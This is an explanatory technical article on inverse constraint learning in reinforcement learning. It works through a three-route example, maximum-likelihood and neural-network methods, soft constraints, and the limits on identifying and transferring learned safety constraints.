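# Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations and reusing them in new environments

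## What can be learned from what a safe demonstrator avoids

Inverse constraint learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what is off limits in a task by observing a demonstrator, a person or program that does the task safely. When the demonstrator passes up a course of action that would have served the task better, a safety constraint may be the reason, and an algorithm can search for the constraint that best explains the choice. Engineers can then use that constraint to train or check other agents, including agents with a different task or a different body.

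Inferring safety rules from demonstrations is appealing because the rules are hard to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, start with a household robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The owner forgets to specify this because a human helper understands it without being told. Other rules are hard to code even though they are easy to state. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gap a driver should leave when merging onto a highway, which can be smaller in slow, dense traffic and must be larger in bad weather.

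### The constrained problem

The formal setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the current situation (where the robot's arm is, where each plate is), and an action is something the agent can do in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number that measures how well an action serves the task, apart from safety. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a recorded sequence of states and actions. States, actions, dynamics and reward make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

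A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a limit. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace the framework to work by Altman in 1999. The cost function $c$ assigns a number to a state and action for breaking, or helping to break, a safety constraint. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's problem essentially like this:

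$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big)\le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later reward and cost count for less, and $\epsilon$ is the limit. The constraint is hard when $\epsilon = 0$. Costs in this formulation are never negative, so an expected total of zero means the policy has no chance of a violation. When $\epsilon$ is above zero, the constraint is soft. For example, if a broken plate has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that breaks one plate in every twenty runs meets the constraint because its expected cost is at most 0.05.

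*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) defines a hard constraint without averages, requiring $c(s_t,a_t)\le 0$ at every step with probability one. Negative values measure a margin of safety, but they cannot offset a later violation.

A safe demonstration proves more about a hard constraint than a soft one. Under a hard constraint, every state and action in a safe trajectory must be permissible. Under a soft constraint, the demonstrator may sometimes take a small risk, so seeing an action in the recordings does not prove that the action is permissible.

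Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy given the reward and the cost function. The inverse problem is to infer the cost function from the reward and the demonstrator's trajectories.

### Why a passed-up reward is evidence

If a competent demonstrator passes up an available action that would have earned more reward, that action was probably forbidden. Nearly all work in the field relies on this inference. Anwar and colleagues illustrate it with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and the reward depends on how quickly an agent arrives. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower, shorter bridge. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there on the reward alone takes the lower bridge. The demonstrator takes the upper one. An observer who knows the reward can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

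Yue and colleagues put the same point formally. An action's reward advantage is the extra reward expected from taking it once and then following the demonstrator's policy, compared with following that policy from the start. If an action has a positive advantage and the demonstrator never takes it, the action must violate the constraint. Otherwise the demonstrator could have earned more reward by taking it, which contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator's policy was optimal. The harm may come later, since an action that looks safe can lead into the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no later action can prevent failure. Kim and colleagues more cautiously call such actions "likely" to be forbidden, while the stronger "must" holds for a perfect demonstrator.

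In a minimal example, three routes, A, B and C, lead to the same goal and earn rewards of 3, 2 and 1. A demonstrator takes B on all five trips. Someone who cared only about reward would have taken A, so A looks forbidden, while B is evidently allowed. The status of C is unknown, because the demonstrator would prefer B to C whether or not C is forbidden. Fifty more trips along B would not resolve this and would only make it less likely that choosing B over A was a slip.

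*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) reports a case similar to route C. In its simulated grid, agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one of the true constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm recovered other constraints from 100 demonstrations but missed this one, because agents would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. The omission is harmless for a robot with the same task, but whether C is safe matters when a robot's task gives the most reward along C. If C is safe, forbidding it as a precaution makes the constraint over-conservative, meaning that it also rules out safe behaviour.

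The conclusion about A does not by itself show which part of A is unsafe. The method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) relies on the fact that every state on a safe trajectory is safe, whereas a trajectory inferred to be unsafe is only known to contain at least one unsafe state. If A and B share their first street, the trips along B show that this street is safe, so the unsafe part of A must be further along.

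### What has to be true for the inference to work

Suppose the demonstrator is a neighbour who walks to the station and is rewarded for getting there quickly. She can take a short cut across a goods yard (A), the high street (B) or the canal towpath (C). If she takes the high street five mornings in a row, does that show that the yard is off limits?

The demonstrator's avoidance of A is evidence of a constraint only if the observer has her reward right. Perhaps she buys bread on the high street, which makes B worth 4 to her and A the worse walk. Liu and colleagues explain that most methods still assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraint account for the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward leaves only the constraint to infer. Sometimes data can support this assumption. Scobee and Sastry inferred a reward from recordings of people crossing an empty floor,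 then used the walks of 16 volunteers around an obstacle to infer where people would not step. Their algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) calls the assumption of a known reward "often unrealistic" and offers a method that does without it, with a proof that the resulting policies are safe. Kim and colleagues object that the method secures safety by restricting the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. Their objection seems fair, because without a known reward we can't identify a higher-reward alternative that the demonstrator passed up, and so have no reason to single out A as suspicious.

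The neighbour must also be close to optimal. She may have walked the high street for years out of habit and never timed the route through the yard. Chou and colleagues allow for limited suboptimality by assuming a bound on how much worse a demonstration can be than the best safe trajectory. If her walk takes 22 minutes and is known to be within 10 percent of the best permitted time, that best time is at least 20 minutes, so any faster route must be off limits. A 21-minute route may or may not be permitted, even though it is faster than hers. With a looser bound, fewer alternatives can be shown to be off limits, and somebody has to supply the bound because it can't be inferred from her walks.

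Avoiding a short cut suggests that it is forbidden only if the demonstrator could have taken it. If she is pushing a pram and the short cut ends in a flight of steps, it was impossible for her but may be permissible for everyone else. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count both kinds of obstacle as constraints. They start with a generic model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays under 100 km/h because of the law and under 4 m/s² because of its engine. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting what that car will do, but it matters for reusing the constraints, because the speed limit also applies to the next car and the engine limit does not.

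She must also have known about the short cut. If she moved in last month and has never noticed the gate, her walking along the high street in the mornings is no evidence about the yard.

Whether she chose B for the bread, out of habit, because of the pram or because she hadn't noticed the gate, the recording shows her choosing B five times. Recording more similar mornings cannot expose the mistaken premise. Support for the premises has to come from outside the demonstrations, for instance from asking her or watching her on a different errand.

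All the demonstrations must also be safe. Scobee and Sastry's method requires that no trajectory violate the constraint, so a single hurried walk across the yard would stop it from forbidding the yard. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, note that existing methods also typically assume either one expert or several with identical objectives, and they propose to infer the shared constraints together with each person's preferences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats restrictive assumptions and large numbers of expert demonstrations as unrealistic for many applications, and infers the constraint from human preferences instead.

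### Copying, inferring a reward, inferring a constraint

A simpler way to use safe demonstrations is to copy them. In behaviour cloning, a program learns directly which action to take in each state. Liu and colleagues point out that small prediction errors take the program off the demonstrated trajectory, where it makes more errors, and that a copied policy is hard to move to an environment with different dynamics. A program that perfectly copies how the neighbour gets to the station also hasn't learned how to get to the library. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen and colleagues object that imitation in general needs new expert trajectories for every new task, and they argue that in safety-critical settings with imperfect experts it would be better to learn only the safety part.

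Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for Markov decision processes. Ng and Russell regarded the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They also showed that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Chou and colleagues add that once a safety constraint enters the reward as a penalty, an observer can no longer tell whether a movement avoided the penalty or improved performance on the task, and the penalty becomes hard to isolate for use elsewhere.

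Anwar and colleagues observe that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task is often easy to specify, so in inverse constraint learning an engineer writes the reward for it, and the algorithm infers the constraints from demonstrations.

Researchers hoped that constraints inferred from demonstrations would transfer from the source environment, where the demonstrations took place, to a target environment with a different reward or different dynamics. Liu and colleagues support this with an example in which the shortest path earns 10 and passes through a certain state, the second-shortest earns 9 and avoids it, and the demonstrator always takes the second-shortest. Either a constraint on that state or any penalty above 1, such as 1.5, would explain the choice. If the second-shortest path earns 8 in a new environment, an agent under the constraint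 still takes it, but an agent with the 1.5 penalty gets 8.5 from the shortest path and so goes through the state that the demonstrator avoided. A much larger penalty would have kept the agent out of that state, but the demonstrations establish only that the penalty exceeds 1.

This argument is about what a correctly inferred constraint would do, and for some years researchers did little to test it. Anwar and colleagues reported in 2021 that agents with different bodies or rewards could reuse their learned constraints. But when Yue and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they found that most work had tested inferred constraints only in the environment they came from, and they called transfer to new environments "largely unexplored".

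### Where the idea came from

Scobee and Sastry trace the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises. Ng and Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000. In robotics, researchers had learned geometric constraints from sets of templates, and local constraints from a single trajectory or task. Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks in 2018. Scobee and Sastry moved it into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models a demonstrator who favours better trajectories but doesn't always choose the best. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidate constraints with a neural network and removed the need for a model of the dynamics. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still see two lines of work. Constrained inverse optimal control needs few demonstrations but typically assumes known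 dynamics and a constraint of known form. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which trains policies as part of the procedure, needs neither assumption but usually requires extensive exploration, during which the agent may violate the constraint it is meant to learn. Zhang and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by learning a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations.

Both lines of work start by fitting a constraint to the available trajectories. The next step is to look for other constraints that fit equally well, because the differences between them show which demonstrations to add. For example, if "A is forbidden" and "A and C are forbidden" both fit, a useful addition is a demonstration of a task whose highest-reward path goes through C. The constraint can then be reused with a new reward or new dynamics, but it needs to be tested there before anyone relies on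 it.

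## Fitting a constraint to demonstrations of one task

In the three-route example, A, B and C earn rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the demonstrator takes B on all five trips. To work out which routes look forbidden, an algorithm needs a model of how often a demonstrator would take each route if some were off limits. It can then compare sets of forbidden routes and keep the set that makes five trips along B most probable. Scobee and Sastry developed this idea into maximum-likelihood constraint inference. Other researchers have since replaced most of the method's parts, but many newer methods still rely on the same comparison.

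### The likelihood of five trips

In Scobee and Sastry's maximum-entropy model, the probability of each permitted trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\tau\mid F)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z(F)},\qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\tau'\ \text{avoiding}\ F}e^{\beta r(\tau')}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and $F$ is the set of forbidden states and actions. A trajectory that enters $F$ has probability zero, and dividing by $Z(F)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At $\beta=0$ every permitted trajectory is equally likely, and at very high values the demonstrator nearly always takes the permitted trajectory with the highest reward.

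With $\beta=1$, the three routes have weights of $e^3=20.1$, $e^2=7.4$ and $e^1=2.7$, which gives the following results:

| Forbidden | Probability of B on one trip | Likelihood of five trips along B | Mismatch, $-\ln P(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 0.0009 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.269 | 0.0014 | 1.31 |
| A | 0.731 | 0.209 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only one route can be forbidden, A is the best choice. The rewards and demonstrations are fixed, so as long as $F$ forbids none of the demonstrations, it affects the likelihood only through $Z(F)$. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding a demonstration. Forbidding A removes 67 percent, and forbidding C removes 9 percent.

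In a larger environment, the algorithm must compute what share of all trajectories would pass through each state at least once. The standard maximum-entropy calculation counts total visits instead, so a trajectory that passes through the same state three times counts three times. Scobee and Sastry changed the calculation to count it once.

### Why likelihood alone forbids too much

The last row of the table has the highest likelihood because B is the only route left, so its probability is 1. But nothing in the five trips shows that C is dangerous. Forbidding another trajectory always makes $Z(F)$ smaller, which raises the probability of all those that remain. An algorithm that may choose any set will therefore forbid every state and action that the demonstrations don't contain.

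Scobee and Sastry add one state, action or feature to the constraint set at a time (a feature is a property such as the colour of a square), always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They also considered restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets. The algorithm stops when the next addition would improve the fit by less than a threshold. Fit is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. The mismatch in the last column is this divergence for five trips along B. Forbidding A reduces it by 1.09, and then forbidding C reduces it by a further 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave C permitted.

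The likelihood would make a poor stopping test because it depends on the number of trips. Once A is forbidden, also forbidding C multiplies the likelihood of five trips by about 5 and that of fifty trips by about six million. The gain in divergence is 0.31 in both cases.

A sparsity penalty has much the same effect as a threshold. Liu and colleagues include a penalty in the objective for each element of the forbidden set. If the penalty is 0.5 per route, subtracted from the average log-likelihood of a trip, then forbidding nothing scores −1.41, forbidding A scores −0.81, and forbidding both A and C scores −1.00, so the algorithm forbids only A. Like the threshold, the penalty favors short explanations, so it leaves C permitted without any evidence that C is safe.

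The threshold is hard to choose because a low one can add false constraints and a high one can miss real ones. Scobee and Sastry used 0.1 for their grid and for their recordings of volunteers, and on the three routes that value would forbid C. In their simulations, lower thresholds produced more false constraints and extra demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the data very closely while many of the inferred constraints were false, so a close fit is weak evidence that the constraints are right. In the experiment with volunteers, the algorithm left some squares of the real obstacle unmarked. A lower threshold might have caught them, but it could also have marked more squares where there was no obstacle.

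Adding constraints one at a time may miss the best combination. But after two additions, the algorithm has removed at least 75 percent of the probability that the best pair would remove, and the guarantee never drops below about 63 percent however many it adds. This guarantee covers only how well the constraints account for the demonstrations, which a false constraint can improve as much as a true one.

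### How much the demonstrator's noise matters

The closer the demonstrator is to optimal, the less their avoidance of C suggests that C is forbidden, and for a perfect optimiser it is no evidence at all. Under this model with $\beta=1$, a demonstrator who cannot use A should take C on 27 percent of trips. Five trips without C would then be unremarkable, but fifty would be very strange unless C were forbidden too. With $\beta=5$, the same demonstrator would take C on only 0.7 percent of trips. Forbidding C then reduces the mismatch by only 0.007, compared with 5.0 for forbidding A. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm stops after forbidding A.

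The conclusion about C therefore depends on how noisy we assume the demonstrator is. Scobee and Sastry assume that the scale of the reward already reflects this noise. An engineer who writes the reward by hand is therefore also setting $\beta$, perhaps without noticing. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of the routes, but it can change which of them the algorithm forbids.

Liu and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, published by Papadimitriou and colleagues in 2023, that infers a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best constraint. If the four rows of the table start out equally probable, five trips along B raise the probability that C is forbidden from 50 to 83 percent at $\beta=1$, but only to 51 percent at $\beta=5$. The distribution makes the influence of the noise assumption easier to see, but someone still has to choose $\beta$.

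The original formula is also exact only when each action has one certain outcome. A driver on an icy road chooses an action but doesn't choose whether the car skids. A model that weights whole trajectories by reward treats a lucky outcome as if the driver had selected it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) instead uses maximum causal entropy, which models each choice using only what the demonstrator knew at the time. As Liu and colleagues explain, this version permits an action if its chance of leading to a forbidden state stays below a tolerance, which the algorithm also infers.

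The step-by-step search is still in use. Shah and colleagues apply it to states that no demonstrator visited, alternating between the search and estimating which demonstrator has which preferences.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking candidates one by one is impractical when states are continuous, as with a robot's joint angles and speeds. Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network, $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Its output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that action $a$ is permissible in state $s$. For a whole trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs at every step, so one clearly forbidden step brings it close to zero.

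Putting $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ in place of the yes-or-no test in the likelihood, and differentiating its logarithm, gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\underset{\tau\in D}{\text{average}}\; g(\tau)\;-\;\underset{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}{\text{average}}\; g(\tau),\qquad g(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the direction to change the parameters so that the network rates $\tau$ as more permissible. The first term averages over the demonstrations $D$ and makes the network more permissive where the demonstrator went. The second averages over trajectories from $\pi_\theta$, a policy trained under the current constraint, and makes the network less permissive where that policy goes. When both sets of trajectories give the same average, the terms cancel and learning stops.

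Suppose the network holds a separate value for each of the three routes, and all three values start out equal. At $\beta=1$ the policy takes A on 67 percent of trips, B on 24 percent and C on 9 percent, while the demonstrator always takes B. The gradient with respect to $\log\zeta$ is then −0.67 for A, +0.76 for B and −0.09 for C, so the first update pushes A's value down about seven times as strongly as C's. Once A is effectively closed, the gradient for C becomes −0.27, and further training forbids C as well. Anwar and colleagues counter this with a sparsity term that pulls the network's outputs towards 1.

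The derivation needs a policy that keeps some randomness, which the training objective rewards through an entropy term, but their reported settings give that term a weight of 0.0 in every experiment. A policy trained purely for reward would settle on B once A was closed and would rarely visit C. The gradient would then contain almost no information about C, so whether C was closed would depend on the network's starting values, the sparsity term and how the network generalises from other routes.

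### The alternating loop

The policy in the gradient has to respect the current constraint, so the algorithm alternates between training a policy and updating the network. In outline:

```
start with a random constraint network ζ and a random policy π
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    policy step:
        train π for high reward, keeping its expected cost
        (1 − ζ of the trajectory) below a small limit ε
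        raise λ while the cost is above ε; lower λ while it is below
    constraint step, repeated several times:
        sample trajectories from π
        reweight them for changes in ζ since π was trained
        raise ζ on the demonstrations, lower ζ on the samples,
        and apply the sparsity term
        stop early if ζ has changed too much since π was trained
return ζ and π
```

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on violations. The policy step solves

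$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(1-\zeta_\theta(\tau))-\epsilon\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness. If route A has a cost of 1 and B has none, A is worth $3-\lambda$ to the policy and B is worth 2. B becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Training raises $\lambda$ until the expected cost comes down to the limit, so nobody has to guess the right price in advance. Anwar and colleagues aim for a hard constraint, but they explain that the limit must be slightly above zero. The network's outputs never quite reach 1, so every trajectory has some cost and no policy could meet a limit of exactly zero.

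Retraining the policy matters when more than one forbidden route earns more than the demonstrator's. Suppose a fourth route, D, earns 2.5 and is also off limits. A policy that maximises reward takes A in the first round, so the network learns to forbid A. In the second round the policy takes D, and the network learns to forbid that too. In the third round the policy takes B, as the demonstrator did. If the training data had included only the first policy's trips, nothing in it would have led the network to forbid D.

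Anwar and colleagues tested the loop on a small racetrack and two simulated robots. On the track, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile, and without a constraint it learned to step back and forth onto one tile instead of completing laps. The robots, one of which had a state described by 113 numbers, had to stay out of a region behind the starting point. The algorithm matched the demonstrator's performance in all three cases, using 1 recorded run on the track, 10 runs for one robot and 45 for the other. A plain classifier, trained to tell an unconstrained agent's trajectories from the demonstrator's, did much worse. An adapted imitation-learning method did as well as the algorithm, and the two differed only in how well they transferred to other agents.

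Demonstrated and generated trajectories often overlap, as when routes A and B share their first street. The gradient then pushes the same states in both directions, which Liu and colleagues say slows training and can mark safe states as forbidden. They report that Peng and Billard addressed this in 2024 by first identifying the generated data that are reliably infeasible, then training the classifier only on those data and the demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses the loop, in the multi-task form introduced by Kim and colleagues, with a constraint that separates the states a learned policy visits from those the demonstrator visits.

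### Fitting a soft constraint

Suppose the demonstrator makes ten trips and takes A once. A method that fits hard constraints would have to treat A as permissible. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the demonstrator's average cost stay within the limit. If A has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the demonstrator is exactly at the limit, while a policy that always takes A has an average cost ten times the limit. The best policy under this constraint takes A on one trip in ten, as the demonstrator did.

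Their procedure also alternates between two steps. The policy step finds the policy with the most reward whose expected cost under the current cost function $c$ is within the limit. The constraint step then changes $c$ to make the policies found so far as costly as possible, while keeping the demonstrator within the limit. In practice it minimises

$$-J_{\text{mix}}(c)+\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;J_{\text{demo}}(c)-\epsilon\big)$$

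where $J_{\text{demo}}(c)$ is the demonstrator's average cost, $J_{\text{mix}}(c)$ is the average cost of a weighted mixture of all the policies so far, and $\kappa$ is a fixed weight. The second term is zero as long as the demonstrator stays within the limit. With a Lagrange multiplier instead of this term, training oscillated, and the share of demonstrations that met the learned constraint started high and then fell. The older policies matter too. When the constraint step used only the latest policy, training on one of the grids tended to cycle or diverge.

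Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the procedure ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the demonstrator, if no other policy earns the same expected reward. The proof uses a cost function proportional to the reward, scaled so that the demonstrator is exactly at the limit and any policy that earns more exceeds it. This cost function only forbids earning more than the demonstrator, which has nothing to do with safety. A procedure could therefore satisfy the theorem by reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour in the source environment without finding the real constraint. The practical version, which uses a mixture of policies, lacks this guarantee, although it did converge in the experiments.

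Someone also has to choose the limit. Gaurav and colleagues argue that any fixed value will do, because multiplying the cost function and the limit by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. But this assumes that costs can take any value, whereas their network only outputs values between 0 and 1. If the limit in the ten-trip example were 0.5, the fit could also assign a cost of 0.44 to the harmless route B and still keep the demonstrator within the limit. The best policy would still take A once in ten trips, so nobody could detect the mistake from its behaviour. In the paper's grid experiments, raising the limit from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 likewise gave more states a high cost and moved the learned function further from the true one.

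When the environment sent 10 percent of moves on one grid in a random direction, the error in the learned cost fell from 0.08 to 0.02. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of states visited. With 50 percent random moves, the error was back at 0.08.

### What repeated training costs

Gaurav and colleagues also ran Anwar and colleagues' method on the same tasks. The error in this table is the mean squared difference between the learned and true costs. Because the true costs are 0 or 1, a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 0.25.

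| Task | Error, Anwar and colleagues | Error, Gaurav and colleagues | Training time, Anwar and colleagues | Training time, Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.11 | 0.08 | 10 h 43 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Grid B | 0.21 | 0.04 | 10 h 37 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Balancing a pole, right side only | 0.21 | 0.02 | 15 h 56 min | 9 h 43 min |
| Balancing a pole near the middle | 0.27 | 0.08 | 16 h 0 min | 7 h 40 min |
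| Four-legged robot | 0.41 | 0.07 | 6 h 48 min | 6 h 25 min |
| Two-legged running robot | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 h 28 min | 9 h 32 min |

The older method did worse than a constant 0.5 on three of the six tasks. This probably understates how well it can perform, since Gaurav and colleagues say that it may need more careful tuning for each task, and they moved the robots' boundary closer to the start than in the original tests. On the two-legged robot, the older method matched the demonstrator's pattern of visits better even though its learned constraint was much less accurate. A method can evidently reproduce behaviour more closely without recovering the constraint more accurately, and someone who plans to reuse the constraint needs it to be accurate.

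The training times are long for such small problems. Each grid has only 49 squares and the data consist of 50 demonstrations, but the settings of Gaurav and colleagues allow 10 rounds of 10,000 practice runs each, or 100,000 in all. Almost all of these runs are used to retrain the policy. Anwar and colleagues avoid some of this retraining by making several constraint updates for each trained policy. They reweight the policy's trajectories by the ratio of the network's new output to its old one, and stop updating when the two versions differ too much. Removing the reweighting or the early stopping worsened performance on one of the robots.

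Exploration can also be dangerous. In the first round the network has learned nothing, so the policy may well take A, and the network learns to forbid A from those trips. They harm nobody in a simulator, but on a real vehicle or in a hospital they would be real violations, and later rounds would protect only against the shortcuts already found. A simulator is not always available. Anwar and colleagues mention industrial plant controllers as a case where even a basic one is hard to build.

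In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) combine expected reward and an assessment of safety in a single value for each action, aiming to balance caution and reward. Quan and colleagues (2024) published an offline method that avoids exploration by working from recorded data alone. Zhang and colleagues aim to learn constraints without unsafe data.

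## Finding out which constraints the demonstrations cannot tell apart

A constraint is identifiable if enough demonstrations would rule out every alternative to it. In the three-route example, the constraint isn't identifiable if the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser, because "A is forbidden" and "A and C are forbidden" fit any number of trips along B equally well. The feasible set contains every constraint under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. A method that returns a single constraint returns one member of this set, and which one may depend on the sparsity penalty, the stopping threshold or the network's starting values.

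### Testing whether a cost function fits

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feasible set by checking every action in every state. Let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the demonstrator's policy from then on, and let $V^c(s)$ be the expected total cost of following that policy from the start. Their difference is the cost that the action adds relative to the demonstrator's average. $A^r(s,a)$ is the action's reward advantage, as before. A cost function belongs to the set if it meets all of these conditions, and only then:

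| Action | Condition on its cost | Three-route example |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator sometimes takes it | $Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)=0$: it adds no cost | B |
| The demonstrator never takes it, and it would earn more ($A^r>0$) | $Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)>0$: it must add cost | A |
| The demonstrator never takes it, and it would not earn more ($A^r\le 0$) | $Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)\le 0$: it must not add cost | C |

The reward advantage is 3 − 2 = 1 for A and 1 − 2 = −1 for C. Under a hard constraint, B has zero cost, so A's cost must be positive. C's cost cannot exceed B's, and costs are never negative, so C's cost is also zero. Every cost function in the set therefore forbids A and permits B and C.

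With a soft constraint, an action A that adds cost also breaks the limit if an optimal demonstrator passes it up despite its higher reward. This is less obvious than with a hard constraint. If she were below the limit, she could take A occasionally and earn more. She must therefore already be at the limit, and anything with a higher cost than her usual behaviour would exceed it.

Yue and colleagues assume either a hard constraint, or a soft one with a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given state. This excludes the demonstrator from the last section who took A on one trip in ten, with a cost of 1 for A and a limit of 0.1. Her average cost is 0.1, so taking A adds 0.9. Because she sometimes takes A anyway, the test would reject the true cost function. In some constrained problems, every optimal policy has to randomise as hers does.

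### Why the test permits C

The condition on A follows from the demonstrator's optimality, but the condition on C does not. She would take B whether or not C was forbidden, so her behaviour is also optimal under a cost function that forbids both A and C, but the test rejects that function.

C has zero cost because Yue and colleagues' definition admits only cost functions that make as few actions as possible costlier than the demonstrator's average. Forbidding A is enough to account for B, so the definition excludes any cost function that also forbids C. C's zero cost therefore reflects a preference for short explanations, as it did with the sparsity penalty.

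This is easy to miss in the later literature. When Yue and colleagues restated the conditions in 2025, they defined the feasible set as all cost functions under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, without restricting it to the smallest. Under that definition, the condition on C is false, as the three routes show.

The 2024 paper is also inconsistent about ties. Suppose a fourth route earns 2, the same as B. According to the paper's informal explanation, a path that earns as much as the demonstrator's and doesn't overlap with it must violate the constraint. The formal conditions put the fourth route in the same row as C and permit it. The formal version is better, because an optimal demonstrator may take B every day out of habit. The informal argument requires a demonstrator who spreads her trips over equally good routes. Even she would have a 1 in 32 chance of taking B five times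 running if only B and the fourth route were open, so five trips along B are decent evidence against the fourth route but not proof.

Yue and colleagues tested their algorithms on four simulated grids. On two of them, the overlap between the learned and true constraints levelled off below 100 percent, because the preference for small constraints left out those that made no difference to the demonstrator's best behaviour. The algorithms were designed to explore efficiently, and they come with a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set to a given accuracy. But even an accurate estimate of the set does not identify which constraint in it is the true one.

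### What more of the same data leaves open

The demonstrator never takes route C. Kim and colleagues observe that if two constraints differ only in states the demonstrator never enters, it isn't clear how to choose between them. The problem is worse with ordinary recordings than in the theory, because the test above requires knowing what the demonstrator would do in every state, including halfway along C. The algorithms of Yue and colleagues get this information by observing the demonstrator's preferred action in each state they explore, but five recordings of walks along B don't provide it. The test also adds up cost over the whole future, so it can't distinguish an action that does harm from one that makes later harm unavoidable, which matters once the dynamics change.

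The size of the cost is also undetermined. For a hard constraint, the solution given by Yue and colleagues reduces to

$$c(s,a)=m(s,a)\,A^r(s,a)$$

where $m(s,a)$ is a multiplier that can't be negative but is otherwise free. A has an advantage of 1, so its cost could be 0.1 or 100. Even with enough varied tasks to determine everything else about a constraint, Kim and colleagues prove only that it is unique up to scaling. This is harmless as long as the constraint is hard, because any positive cost closes A. Under a soft constraint with a limit of 0.1, however, a robot may take A on one trip in ten if A costs 1, but on only one in a hundred if it costs 10.

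Reward and cost can also explain the same behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of the usual problem, where the constraint is known and the reward is unknown. In their smallest example, a demonstrator chooses with some randomness between two actions worth 0 and 2, and may choose the better one at most 75 percent of the time. Without the limit, she would choose it 88 percent of the time, so the limit reduces her rate to 75 percent.

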